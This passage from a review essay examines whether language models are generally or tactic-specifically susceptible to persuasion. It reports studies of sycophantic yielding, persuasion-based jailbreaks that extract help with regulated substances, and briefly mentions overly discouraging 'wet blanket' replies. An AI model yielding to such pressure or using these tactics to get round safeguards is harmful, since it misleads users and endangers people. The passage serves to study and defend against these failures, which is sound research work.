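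Researchers have explained compliance techniques in more varied ways. In the foot-in-the-door technique, the persuader makes a small request before a larger one. In the door-in-the-face technique, the persuader opens with a request so large that the other person refuses, then asks for less. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of persuasive language, links foot-in-the-door to commitment and door-in-the-face to reciprocity, since the smaller request looks like a concession that deserves one in return. It explains the "that's not all" technique, in which a seller improves an offer before the customer has answered, by the feeling of debt it creates. Reminding people that they are free to refuse also increases compliance, apparently because it makes a request less threatening.

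If these explanations are right, a person could be susceptible to one technique and not another. Someone who hates to seem inconsistent, for example, won't necessarily feel indebted when another person makes a concession. But knowing why a technique works on average isn't enough to know whether different people fall for different techniques.

### Are some people persuadable in general?

The two-route theory allows for stable differences between people, such as in need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who score high on it respond more to the quality of arguments, while people who score low rely more on cues, such as whether the speaker is a celebrity. Which group is easier to persuade therefore depends on the tactic. Simply Psychology notes that the evidence is correlational, so something else about these people could explain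 the difference.

Petty and Cacioppo describe a set of studies by Snyder and DeBono (1985) that comes closer to a tactic-specific weakness. The studies concern self-monitoring, the tendency to monitor the impression one makes. Participants saw either three advertisements that sold an image or three that described the product, then reported how much they would pay. For a flavoured coffee, the image advertisement promised a cosy evening and the descriptive one listed the flavours. High self-monitors would pay more after the image advertisements, and low self-monitors after the descriptive ones. An advertiser who tested only image advertisements would wrongly conclude that high self-monitors were easier to sell to in general.

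Petty and Cacioppo think both groups took the central route. In their view, both groups judged the coffee on its merits but disagreed about what those merits were, since someone who cares about appearances may see a product's image as a good reason to buy it. If they're right, a specific susceptibility can arise within a single route.

Other differences between people complicate the trade-off. A 1988 study by Sorrentino and colleagues, which Kruglanski and Thompson cite, examined certainty orientation, a preference for sticking with what is already clear. People high in this trait were more influenced by an expert source when the issue mattered to them than when it didn't, whereas the theory predicts that greater involvement weakens the influence of such cues.

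Children may be the closest thing to a generally persuadable group, but even they seem more susceptible to some tactics than others. Petty and Cacioppo cite evidence that children respond more to appeals based on their own behaviour and self-image than to arguments about the issue. They suggest that children start wanting correct opinions before they can evaluate arguments well, so they rely on what other people say and do.

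### When the listener recognises the tactic

Listeners may also recognise that someone is trying to persuade them, which is the basis of the Persuasion Knowledge Model that Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), people who recognise this may resist or reinterpret the message. The paper gives the example of an influencer who is paid to recommend a product on social media. Followers who know about the payment may question the recommendation, while those who don't may go by the influencer's looks or popularity.

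Learning to recognize persuasion could help people resist many tactics or only a few, depending on what they learn. Someone who thinks "this person wants something from me" has a reason to be careful with everything that person says, but learning only that influencers are paid to promote products may leave people no better prepared for a fake deadline. Inoculation studies, which expose people to weakened forms of manipulation in advance, can test how far such learning carries over to other tactics.

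Hölbling and colleagues also say that recognising a persuasion attempt often leads people to take the central route. If so, a clumsy compliment could fail and also make the listener examine arguments they would otherwise have let pass.

People also differ in how well they recognize a tactic, which is another reason to test several wordings of each one. Two people may react differently to one flattering message because one of them is better at spotting flattery, rather than because the other enjoys it more. Experimenters should therefore also ask participants whether they noticed an attempt to persuade them.

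Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis measures how well language models persuade people, although its title might suggest that it directly answers the question about models' own susceptibility. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, it found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between messages from models and messages from humans (a standardised effect of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09). The studies used older models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their results varied a lot. These results are not evidence of how easily a model gives in, because the ability to persuade others and the tendency to yield to them could be quite unrelated.

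### Why two routes can produce one weakness

A simplified version of the trade-off shows what the two-route theory predicts about general susceptibility. Petty and Cacioppo give no such formula, but it captures the main idea. Let $e_i$ be how much listener $i$ elaborates, from 0 to 1. Let $Q_t$ be how convincing the arguments in tactic $t$ are to someone who examines them, and let $C_t$ be how appealing its cues are to someone who doesn't. The tactic's pull on the listener is then

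$$P_{it} = e_i Q_t + (1-e_i)\,C_t.$$

The difference in pull between two listeners is

$$P_{1t} - P_{2t} = (e_1 - e_2)(Q_t - C_t).$$

A listener who thinks less feels a stronger pull from any tactic whose cues are better than its arguments. Suppose one listener thinks hard ($e = 0.9$) and another thinks little ($e = 0.3$). Flattery with no argument behind it ($Q=0$, $C=1$) has a pull of 0.1 on the first and 0.7 on the second. A slightly less appealing bogus authority ($Q=0$, $C=0.8$) has a pull of 0.08 on the first and 0.56 on the second. The order reverses only when the arguments are better than the cues. A sound proof from an unimpressive stranger ($Q=1$, $C=0$), for example, has a pull of 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second.

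A person can therefore have two routes to persuasion and still have one general weakness to manipulation, which is not thinking hard enough. Flattery, false authority and invented popularity would all exploit it. People who think harder would be more easily persuaded by good arguments, but that is hardly a weakness. If the theory held for language models, an experiment that used only poor arguments for false answers would find a general susceptibility, even though the models had two routes.

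People would have specific weaknesses if a cue's appeal also depended on the listener. The formula uses a single $C_t$ for each tactic, but flattery might appeal strongly to one person and hardly at all to another who defers to experts. The formula would then need a separate value for each listener and tactic. This is consistent with the elaboration likelihood model but doesn't follow from its two routes.

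Under the unimodel, persuasion has only one route, but a person can still be more susceptible to some tactics than to others, because people apply the same kind of if-then reasoning to different rules. Kruglanski and Thompson contrast a devout person, for whom a religious text may outweigh any secular argument, with someone so distrustful of institutions that even a flawed argument seems more relevant than an expert's reputation. A language model could likewise have a single process for evaluating what users tell it and still give far too much weight to credentials and hardly any to compliments.

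On either theory, a general weakness would come from something that affects the response to many tactics, such as little scrutiny or a low threshold for accepting a conclusion. A specific weakness would come from differences in what each listener finds convincing. The number of routes doesn't show which of these matters more, in people or in language models.

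## When a user presses for agreement, does the choice of tactic matter?

On average, the choice of tactic can make little difference. In SycoEval-EM, Peng and colleagues had 19 models play an emergency doctor while a simulated patient pressed for unnecessary care. Five tactics worked about equally well, while the models ranged from never giving in to always giving in. Peng and colleagues conclude that the weakness is general, but their data can't rule out that individual models are especially vulnerable to particular tactics. Experiments that report each model's response to each tactic have found such vulnerabilities.

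### Nineteen models as emergency doctors

The patients made three requests that clinical guidelines advise against: a CT scan for a typical migraine, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, and opioids for back pain three days after a lifting injury. The model playing the doctor received the relevant guideline, along with instructions to be empathetic and give medically sound advice. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played the patient and used one of five tactics.

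- Fear: the patient dreads a catastrophe such as a brain tumour.
- Anecdote and social proof: friends supposedly got the treatment, or an earlier doctor always ordered it.
- Persistence and challenge: the patient demands the treatment and disputes the doctor's judgement.
- Preemptive assertion: the patient acts as if the decision has already been made.
- Citation pressure: the patient mentions supposed studies and questions whether the doctor is up to date.

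Each conversation lasted ten exchanges. Peng and colleagues ran every combination of model, request and tactic five times, for a total of 1,425 conversations. A panel of three judge models voted on whether the doctor had agreed to the request. Two physicians rated 95 of the conversations, and their verdicts almost always matched the panel's.

The five tactics succeeded at similar rates, from 35.1% for preemptive assertion to 39.3% for citation pressure, and none of the ten pairwise differences was statistically significant. Success varied far more by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never yielded, GPT-5 yielded in 17.3% of its encounters, and Mistral Medium 3.1 yielded in all 75 of its encounters.

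The researchers also fitted a logistic regression in which each model had its own baseline. On the log-odds scale, these baselines had a standard deviation of 2.44, so a model one standard deviation above average had about 11 times the average model's odds of yielding. The formula for the intraclass correlation then gives

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{2.44^2}{2.44^2 + 3.29} = \frac{5.95}{9.24} \approx 0.64.$$

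Differences between models therefore explained about 64% of the variation that remained after accounting for tactic and request. This figure is approximate because the regression assumes the baselines follow a bell curve, whereas the observed rates cluster towards the two ends. By comparison, citing studies instead of anecdotes multiplied the odds of yielding by only 1.16, and the 95% confidence interval (0.81 to 1.69) included no effect.

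Peng and colleagues take this to mean that "models vulnerable to one form of pressure are generally vulnerable to all forms". They infer that developers may not need a separate defence against each tactic and should instead aim for a more basic disposition to reason from evidence under social pressure.

### What the equal averages leave open

The regression has no model-by-tactic interaction, so it can't show whether a model is unusually weak to one tactic. Equal averages can't show this either, as the first two invented tables illustrated. Peng and colleagues report rates on each request separately by model and by tactic, but not for each model under each tactic. That breakdown would have only 15 encounters per cell, enough to reveal an extreme weakness but little else.

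For some models, though, the published totals are enough to show roughly how they responded to each tactic. Mistral Medium 3.1 must have yielded to every tactic every time, and five other models each yielded at most once in 75 encounters. Llama 4 Maverick yielded in every antibiotic and CT encounter and in 16 of the 25 opioid encounters. Each tactic was used in 10 of the antibiotic and CT encounters and five of the opioid ones, so each must have worked at least 10 times out of 15. These seven models either mostly yielded or almost always resisted, whatever the patient tried. In this sample, then, yielding to one tactic almost certainly predicts yielding to another.

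The models in the middle are harder to judge. GPT-5 Mini yielded in 35 of 75 encounters. It could have yielded seven times to each of the five tactics, or never to two of them and more often to the other three. These results therefore don't show which tactics a developer should worry about.

The test for differences between tactics was also fairly weak. Peng and colleagues calculated that it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 15 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Because six of the 19 models yielded always or almost never, two tactics would have to differ by about 22 points among the other 13 to produce a 15-point gap overall. The researchers warn against reading their result as proof that the tactics are exactly equal.

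### Was it just persistence?

All five patients were persistent, including the four assigned a tactic other than persistence. Their instructions were to expect several refusals, briefly acknowledge the doctor's point, then return to the request and keep escalating. If repeated pressure caused most of the persuasion, the five averages would be close even if the tactics differed a lot in effect when used once. The experiment also had no patient who asked and accepted the answer, so it can't show how much any of the tactics added.

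Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of this in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. They asked eight recent models 200 questions, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and then pushed an answer or opinion for three turns. They used the same words to push it in all 13 conditions. In one condition, the user only repeated those words. In the other 12, the user first added a fallacy, such as an appeal to popularity, or an emotional opening, such as an expression of despair.

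Models adopted the user's answer 15.0% of the time when the user simply repeated it, compared with 12.9% when the user added a fallacy and 13.2% when the user added an emotional opening. When Yang and colleagues compared responses from the same model to the same question, both additions lowered the rate by a little over three percentage points.

Repeated pressure didn't add much either. Of the answers that models had adopted by the end, 84% first appeared right after the first push. When models changed their answers, simple disagreement usually seems to have been enough. This may not hold for the medical conversations, which were longer and had the patient come up with new things to say at each turn.

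### The request matters more than the tactic

In SycoEval-EM, models gave in to 44.0% of requests for CT scans, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids. This order held under all five tactics. Peng and colleagues suspect that models have learned more about the vivid dangers of opioids than about the diffuse harms of an unnecessary scan, although the experiment can't confirm this.

Individual models differed a lot in which requests they granted. GPT-5 never agreed to opioids or antibiotics but ordered the CT scan 52% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini both yielded in 46.7% of encounters overall, but in quite different places:

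| | Opioids | Antibiotics | CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56% | 32% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 52% |

Each figure comes from only 25 encounters, but the gap on opioids between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini is far too large to be chance. The order of the two models also reverses from one request to another, so the interaction between model and request would remain on any scale. This weakness is specific to a kind of request rather than to a tactic. The regression also left out the interaction between model and request.

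The best tactic may also depend on the request. For CT scans, fear worked 50.5% of the time and citations 42.1%, but for opioids, fear worked 22.1% of the time and citations 34.7%. This may be because a scan could settle the patient's worry about a brain tumour, whereas fear gives the doctor little reason to prescribe an opioid. Each rate is based on 95 encounters, and a difference like this could appear by chance among so many possible comparisons, so this is a hypothesis for another experiment.

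The type of question also mattered most in the 13-condition experiment. Models adopted the user's false answer 1.3% of the time on easily checked facts and 29.7% of the time on hard logic puzzles. They endorsed the user's personal choice, for which there was no right answer, in 77.0% of conversations. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues removed each factor and its interactions from their regression and measured how much the fit worsened. The full regression had a McFadden's R², a measure of fit, of 0.523. Removing the type of question lowered it by 0.485, removing the model by 0.139, and removing the tactic by only 0.009.

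Unlike the medical study, this analysis includes an interaction between model and tactic. Removing tactic makes the regression only slightly worse, which is therefore better evidence that specific weaknesses are small. However, the regression groups the 13 conditions into three classes: plain repetition, fallacy and emotion. If one model were weak to false authority and another to false popularity, the regression would miss both weaknesses because it classes both tactics as fallacies.

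In at least one exception, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement of personal choices fell from 85% to 30% when the user's mood went from joy to despair between the second and third turns. When the user was in despair throughout, the model endorsed 72% at the third turn. The change in mood apparently made the model reconsider in a way that steady despair didn't.

### Models with different weak spots

Other experiments break down their results by model and tactic, which SycoEval-EM does not. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions in six languages and then challenged their answers in four ways. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer. The first figure in each cell is for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the second is for a multilingual test of academic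 knowledge.

| | Flat contradiction | "Most people disagree" | "Are you sure?" | Emotional appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56%, 69% | 41%, 60% | 39%, 50% | 60%, 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31%, 42% | 47%, 42% | 25%, 39% | 41%, 51% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39%, 48% | 17%, 14% | 13%, 14% | 16%, 18% |

Susceptibility is partly general here, since Llama gave in more than GPT-5.4 mini to every challenge on both tests. But GPT-5.4 mini was more than twice as likely to give in to a flat contradiction as to any other challenge, while Llama was most susceptible to emotional appeals. GPT-5.4 mini also gave in more than Qwen to contradiction and much less than Qwen to the other challenges. This reversal is less certain than the overall difference in which challenges work best on each model, because GPT-5.4 mini gave in to contradiction only five to eight points more than Qwen, and the same questions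 recur in six languages.

Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, found a sharper contrast among 19 small and medium-sized open models. The models read claims from the US National Climate Assessment and chose which of four confidence levels the assessment gave each claim. Mistral-7B was right 52.9% of the time without pressure but only 4.3% when the user said that leading climate scientists disagreed. Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 31.8% to 28.3% when told that the scientists disagreed, but to 14.7% when the user asked whether it was sure. Koneru and colleagues conclude that "user pressure is not a single axis of difficulty".

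These profiles are hard to reconcile with the claim that models weak to one form of pressure are weak to all. Small models may have more uneven weaknesses than large ones, which would partly explain why these results differ from SycoEval-EM's. It is less clear that the models are weak specifically to authority, emotion or doubt. Pokharel and Agrawal call their flat contradiction "authoritative", but in their example the user only tells the model that it is incorrect and asks it to reconsider, without citing any authority.

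### Is it the tactic or the template?

The climate prompts also differed in which answer they mentioned. The appeal to scientists named the wrong answer that the user wanted, while the sceptical question named the right answer and cast doubt on it. A model that tends to copy whatever answer the user mentions would appear susceptible to appeals to authority, even if mentioning scientists had no effect.

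Naming an alternative answer can have a large effect. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited SycEval, a benchmark with four escalating levels of objection: a bare challenge, a claim of expertise, a made-up justification and a fake citation. When the objection comes after the model's answer, only the last two levels name an alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues added one to the weaker objections and changed nothing else. Across five comparisons on small open models, this raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 48.9 percentage points.

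The effect of naming an alternative answer depended on whether the original template already included one. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote free-form answers, naming an alternative added 49.5 points to the bare challenge and 47.5 to the claim of expertise. The two levels that already named one changed by only a few points. Someone who used the original templates to compare claimed expertise with a fake citation could therefore attribute to the citation an effect that came mostly from naming the answer.

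*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap. The models changed 4 to 11% of their answers when the user only asked "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34% when the user asserted something false.

A prompt template can even make models appear to have different weak spots. Benchmarks often tell a model to reply with a single letter so that a program can grade it. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then caved 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often, a statistically significant difference between the models. The instruction's wording also differed between the two positions, but the effect still depended on the model in a free-form test that kept the wording identical. In that test, moving the instruction lowered caving by 5.1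 points in Llama-3.1-8B and made no meaningful difference in Qwen3-4B.

Ordinary differences in wording also matter. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compares 12 independently written ways of applying pressure with a standard script on three small models. On average, correct answers collapsed less often under the new wordings, by 13 points in one model and 29 in another. For Qwen 3.5 4B, individual wordings ranged from 22 points less effective than the standard script to 8 points more. That range is as wide as many of the gaps between tactics in the table above.

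SycoEval-EM avoids some of these problems. The patient asked for the same treatment under every tactic, and the model playing the patient wrote new messages in each encounter, so the averages don't depend on one phrase. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* also named the same answer in every condition and used three wordings for most of its openings. The tactic mattered least in these two experiments, which controlled these features best, so some of the larger differences reported elsewhere are probably due to other parts of the prompt.

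### Do sycophancy tests measure one thing?

An audit of Google's Gemini models seems to contradict SycoEval-EM. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave eight Gemini variants 350 prompts in seven categories and had a Gemini model score the replies for sycophancy from 1 to 5. Without a protective instruction, category averages ranged from 1.72 for requests to help with something unethical to 3.27 for demands that the model praise the user's intellect or abilities.

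However, the categories differ in subject as well as tactic. A user who demands praise wants something different from a user who wants help with a dubious scheme, so the gap between those categories doesn't show that flattery-seeking is a stronger tactic. The fairest comparison is between false statements backed by claimed expertise, which averaged 1.98, and false assumptions about the world, which averaged 1.94. Claimed expertise made almost no difference in that comparison, although the two categories used different false claims.

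The audit does contain signs of a general tendency. All eight variants were most sycophantic when users demanded praise. A short instruction to put truth above agreement and challenge false premises cut the sycophancy score for those prompts from 3.27 to 1.28 and brought the average across all categories close to the minimum. But the instruction was broad enough to cover most kinds of sycophancy, so its effect doesn't show that they share a cause.

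Keough also reports that sycophancy correlated at 0.40 with untruthfulness and at 0.36 with failure to refuse. These correlations are not evidence that yielding to one tactic predicts yielding to another, because each compares two scores that the same judge gave to the same reply. If a reply made a bad impression on the judge, the judge could have scored it worse on every measure.

How separate the failures look also depends on who scores them. On 73 replies, human raters' scores for sycophancy and failure to refuse correlated at 0.71, while the Gemini judge's correlated at only 0.07. The human panel is a poor standard because it had only five members, including Keough and three relatives. Still, the judge reached some odd verdicts by treating refusal and flattery as separate. One Gemini model told a user who had "invented" a colour called Blellow that the colour was a breakthrough. The reply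 got the maximum score for sycophancy, but on the audit's pass/fail measure it counted as having challenged the user, because the user hadn't asked for anything harmful.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) approached the question with the methods psychologists use to develop personality tests. Across three studies, 877 participants read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The final eight items fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. In the confirmatory study, correlations between the three factors ranged from 0.44 to 0.58. A one-factor model fitted the ratings significantly worse, but a general factor still accounted for an estimated 61 to 70% of the variance in total scores, depending on the study.

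By this measure, sycophancy has a general factor and three distinguishable facets. The general factor may partly reflect the experiment's design, though. In the last two studies, the conversations came from chatbots that Rehani and colleagues had instructed either to be agreeable and flattering or to challenge the user. Agreement and flattery rose together because one instruction covered both. The ratings also measure how a chatbot comes across, so they can't show whether the facets have separate mechanisms inside a model or whether different tactics elicit different facets.

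A total score can also hide opposite reactions. People trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more, while uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. Raters in preference training might therefore reward one kind of sycophancy and punish another, so the two kinds wouldn't necessarily increase or decrease together.

More recent models seem to yield less overall. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models in scenes where a user insists, begs, flatters or grieves. Across two sets of scenes, models that scored higher on a public capability index gave in less often (correlations of −0.64 to −0.69). Peng and colleagues found no consistent relationship with recency or capability among their 19 models, but they didn't formally test for one. The trend across 60 models is more convincing, and it suggests that some part of susceptibility falls with each generation.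 In Parikh's study, how a model held firm or gave in depended more on its developer. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feeling, give a warning and offer an alternative, while OpenAI's did less of all three.

Developers' own results have a similar limitation to the overall averages above. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety testing, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A sycophancy score alone can't show whether a model has become better at judging when to agree or more disagreeable with everyone.

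## When a model should refuse, does the choice of tactic matter?

The choice of tactic seems to matter more for refusals than for disagreements about facts. In a 2026 experiment by Meincke and colleagues, one tactic raised compliance by 36 percentage points and two others by only 7, though much of the difference between tactics may come from how the experimenters worded them. Every tactic raised compliance at least a little on every model, which suggests a general weakness, but in another experiment one tactic worked on some models and backfired on others.

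### Seven principles on three reasoning models

Meincke and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, so the models deliberated in writing before answering. In each conversation, the user asked for help making one of six regulated substances. For each of Cialdini's seven principles, the researchers wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control prompt that didn't but was similar in length, tone and context. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and version 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

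After a pilot, the researchers chose substances that models neither always refused nor always helped with. This avoids most floor and ceiling effects, but it also makes the models look easier to persuade than they would be across all dangerous requests. The scoring was also generous, because the headline figures include partial help, such as answers that left out exact measurements (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*).

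Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. The table pools the three models and six substances.

| Principle | Control | With the principle | Increase (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.5 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.7 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.4 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.5 |
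| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.4 |

The odds ratio is the factor by which a principle multiplies the odds of compliance. Commitment raised compliance from 47% to 83%, which increased the odds from 0.89 to 4.88, a factor of 5.5. Commitment has by far the largest odds ratio, with unity and social proof some way behind. The bottom three are too close to rank because rounding in the published percentages could change their order.

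Meincke and colleagues also looked at each model separately. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Each combination had 3,000 conversations per version, so the other two increases were probably small.

Pooling hides a lot of variation and tends to shrink the odds ratio. Suppose a tactic multiplies the odds of compliance by nine in two models, raising compliance from 10 to 50% in one and from 50 to 90% in the other. Average compliance then rises from 30 to 70%, an odds ratio of only 5.4. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with one of the six requests rose from 6 to 66% when the request seemed to come from a relative instead of a stranger. That is an odds ratio of about 30, compared with 2.7 for unity overall. An example chosen for a news article is probably among the largest effects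 in the study, but unity clearly worked much better in some combinations of model and request than in others.

### How much of the difference is wording?

Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of the principles, because the wording of the prompts affected compliance so much. No control prompt applied the principle under test, yet compliance ranged from 19% with the control for liking to 57% with the control for social proof. This 38-point gap is larger than the effect of any principle. The control for social proof already hinted that the topic was commonplace, so that comparison measured how much a second hint of popularity adds to the first.

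The control prompts mattered even more in the team's 2025 study of GPT-4o mini, which they now call preliminary. Across 28,000 conversations, half asking for an insult and half for help making a regulated substance, persuasion raised compliance from about 33% to 72%. Meincke and colleagues report that compliance with the substance request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across the seven control prompts, with the same model and substance. The 99.9% rate was for the liking control, so the liking tactic had almost no room to raise compliance and did not raise it.

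The 2026 study tested only one wording of each principle. Its 9,000 persuasive conversations per principle are enough to measure compliance with that prompt to within about one percentage point, but not to tell whether a different wording would change the result.

The wordings weren't a random sample either. Two of the researchers, Meincke and Shapiro, told Dolan that newer models comply much less when they detect a persuasion tactic, so the team had to make some of its cues less conspicuous. During testing, one model's reasoning included a remark that the user was trying to flatter it. The 21 increases therefore show that each principle can increase compliance in each model when carefully worded. A clumsier version could have no effect or reduce compliance.

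Small differences in content may matter too. Meincke and Shapiro also said that models comply more when they read that a survey of people favours a request, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. In 2025, however, GPT-4o mini's compliance with the substance request rose from 1.0% to 17.5% when social-proof prompts gave a high figure, rather than a low one, for how often other language models had complied.

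Differences between tactics were much smaller in an experiment that used three wordings of each tactic and the same neutral control for all of them. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models hospital cases with an unsafe instruction, such as skipping the verification of a critical test result. The models chose between two unsafe actions and two safe ones. The instruction could come with six kinds of pressure, including an order from a superior, a lack of time, and a claim that colleagues had already gone along with it. When the prompt contained no safety reminder, models chose an unsafe action 14.3% of the time without pressure and 16.0% of the time with an order from a superior, the most effective kind of pressure (odds ratio 1.14).

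These figures need some caution, because the overall rate Omar and colleagues give for prompts without a reminder, 16.6%, is higher than the rate for any single condition. Still, the kinds of pressure ranked similarly in invented cases and in cases based on real discharge notes, so the small differences between them are probably not just noise. Most of the unsafe choices seem to have come from the instruction itself or from poor clinical judgement. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found something similar for disagreements, where simply repeating an answer worked as well as adding a fallacy or an emotional opening.

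### Does commitment work by precedent?

Commitment has the largest effect of the tactics in the 2026 study and perhaps the least social content. In the persuasive version, the assistant helps with an easier request of the same kind before the user makes the harder one. In the control, the user makes only the harder request. The two versions therefore differ in what the assistant has already done, as well as in what the user says.

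Psychologists would explain the effect in a person by a wish to be consistent. In a language model, precedent might be enough. A model continues text, so if the assistant has just answered one question of a certain kind, the most likely continuation may be that it answers the next one too. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites two findings that fit this explanation, both from methods that don't rely on flattery or a sense of obligation. Putting hundreds of examples of compliance in a prompt makes models more likely to grant harmful requests, and inserting examples of refusal makes attacks less successful.

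Not every earlier answer makes a model more likely to comply, though. In one condition of Jordan's own experiment, models answered a harmless factual question before receiving a request on the same topic that they often refused. This lowered compliance in all nine models, including the three that Meincke and colleagues tested. GPT-5 mini's compliance, for example, fell from 46.0% to 11.5%. The earlier request presumably has to resemble the one that follows it. The comparison with Meincke and colleagues is loose, because Jordan requested opinions rather than instructions.

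An experimenter could test the two explanations by presenting the earlier exchange as part of someone else's conversation. The effect should mostly disappear if it depends on consistency with the model's own behaviour, but much of it should remain if any precedent is enough.

Jordan also reports that commitment raised GPT-5 mini's rate from 32.7 to 65.8% in the 2026 study. Each model contributed equally to the pooled rates, so the other two must have gone from about 54 to 92% on average. The increases are similar in percentage points (33 and 37), but the odds ratios differ (about 4 and 9), so whether commitment worked equally well on all three models depends on the scale used.

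Excluding commitment lowers the average increase from 16 points to 12. Social cues still have a real effect, but commitment, the tactic that stands out most, may work for a different reason from the others. That difference doesn't matter to an attacker, but it matters for whether the tactics exploit a shared weakness, since a model could become much less responsive to social cues and still follow precedents.

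### Do models have persuasive fingerprints?

The argument that models are weak to particular tactics relies largely on rankings. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, researchers used a model without the usual safeguards to rewrite 520 harmful requests, once for each of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion. They sent the rewrites to six open models and ranked the principles for each model by how informative the harmful replies were. Authority came first in Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but last in Llama 3. Scarcity came first in Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 but sixth in Phi-4.

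The models' rankings are more alike than the word "fingerprint" suggests. Reciprocity came last in five of the six models, and commitment was fifth or sixth in all of them. The average Spearman correlation between two models' rankings is 0.52, and only one of the 15 pairs, Llama 3 and Phi-4, is negatively correlated. Six unrelated rankings would rarely agree this well, so some principles were generally stronger than others, at least as the rewriting model expressed them.

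Some of the remaining disagreement could be chance. The study gives no confidence intervals, and some scores are very low. Llama 2's replies to the persuasive prompts averaged about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 520 requests, the standard error of each principle's average could be as large as 0.01, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between principles would mean little. The researchers could test this by splitting the requests in half at random and ranking the principles in each half. If a model's two rankings agree much better with each other than with those of other models, then the models do differ in which principles work best on them, at least for this set of prompts.

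They might still result from how the requests were rewritten. One model wrote all the rewrites, and the study has no neutral rewrites for comparison. Rewriting can also change more than the persuasion principle. In the study's example, the appeal to unity, or shared identity, also gives the request a worthy purpose that the original lacked. A model that responds to worthy purposes would then appear susceptible to unity.

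The study's success rates are also hard to compare, because the researchers counted a request as a success if any of its seven rewrites worked but gave the original request only one chance. Phi-4's rate rose from 0.8% to 29.4% and Vicuna's from 19.4% to 71.7%. Trying the original request seven times would have raised the rates to at most about 5% for Phi-4 and 78% for Vicuna. The rewrites therefore had some effect on Phi-4 and, by the same calculation, on Llama 2 and Gemma 3. The increases in Vicuna, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 could come entirely from the extra chances.

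The ranking of tactics can also change from one request to another within the same model. In the 2025 study, scarcity raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with the insult request by 72 points and authority raised it by 41, but for the substance request, authority raised it by 91 points and scarcity by 29. When Meincke and colleagues tried other insults and substances, commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the others varied. Someone who tested only one of these requests could have mistaken its ranking for a property of the model.

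Rankings from different experiments don't match well either. Commitment had the largest odds ratio in the 2026 study but was near the bottom in the rewriting study. Scarcity was at the top in the rewriting study and near the bottom in the 2026 study. Overall, the correlation between the 2026 study's order by odds ratio and the rewriting study's order by average rank is zero. The two studies tested very different versions of commitment, because a single rewritten message can't contain an earlier answer from the model.

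Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PsychJail*, report from observational data that four small open models differed in which tactics preceded a failure.

### What a positive effect everywhere means

An increase in all 21 combinations shows that the weaknesses are widespread, but not that yielding to one tactic predicts yielding to another. Every effect could be positive even if authority worked far better on one model and unity far better on another.

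The 2026 result counts against an extreme version of the specific view, in which each model is weak to a few tactics and immune to the rest. But three models are too few to show whether those more susceptible to one principle are also more susceptible to another, however many conversations each model has.

A change in how the tactics rank would be better evidence against a single weakness. But the evidence that the ranking really changes is weaker than the evidence that the effects are positive, because wording, the choice of request and noise can each alter a ranking. The two findings fit one general weakness, with some tactics stronger than others, about as well as they fit several weaknesses that most models share.

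### A tactic that helps on one model and backfires on another

Jordan's main experiment gives much clearer evidence of an interaction. It tests door-in-the-face, a tactic that follows a request too large to grant with a smaller one. The tactic raised compliance from 16.7% to 50.0% in the original field experiment on people, but its average effect across later studies is small.

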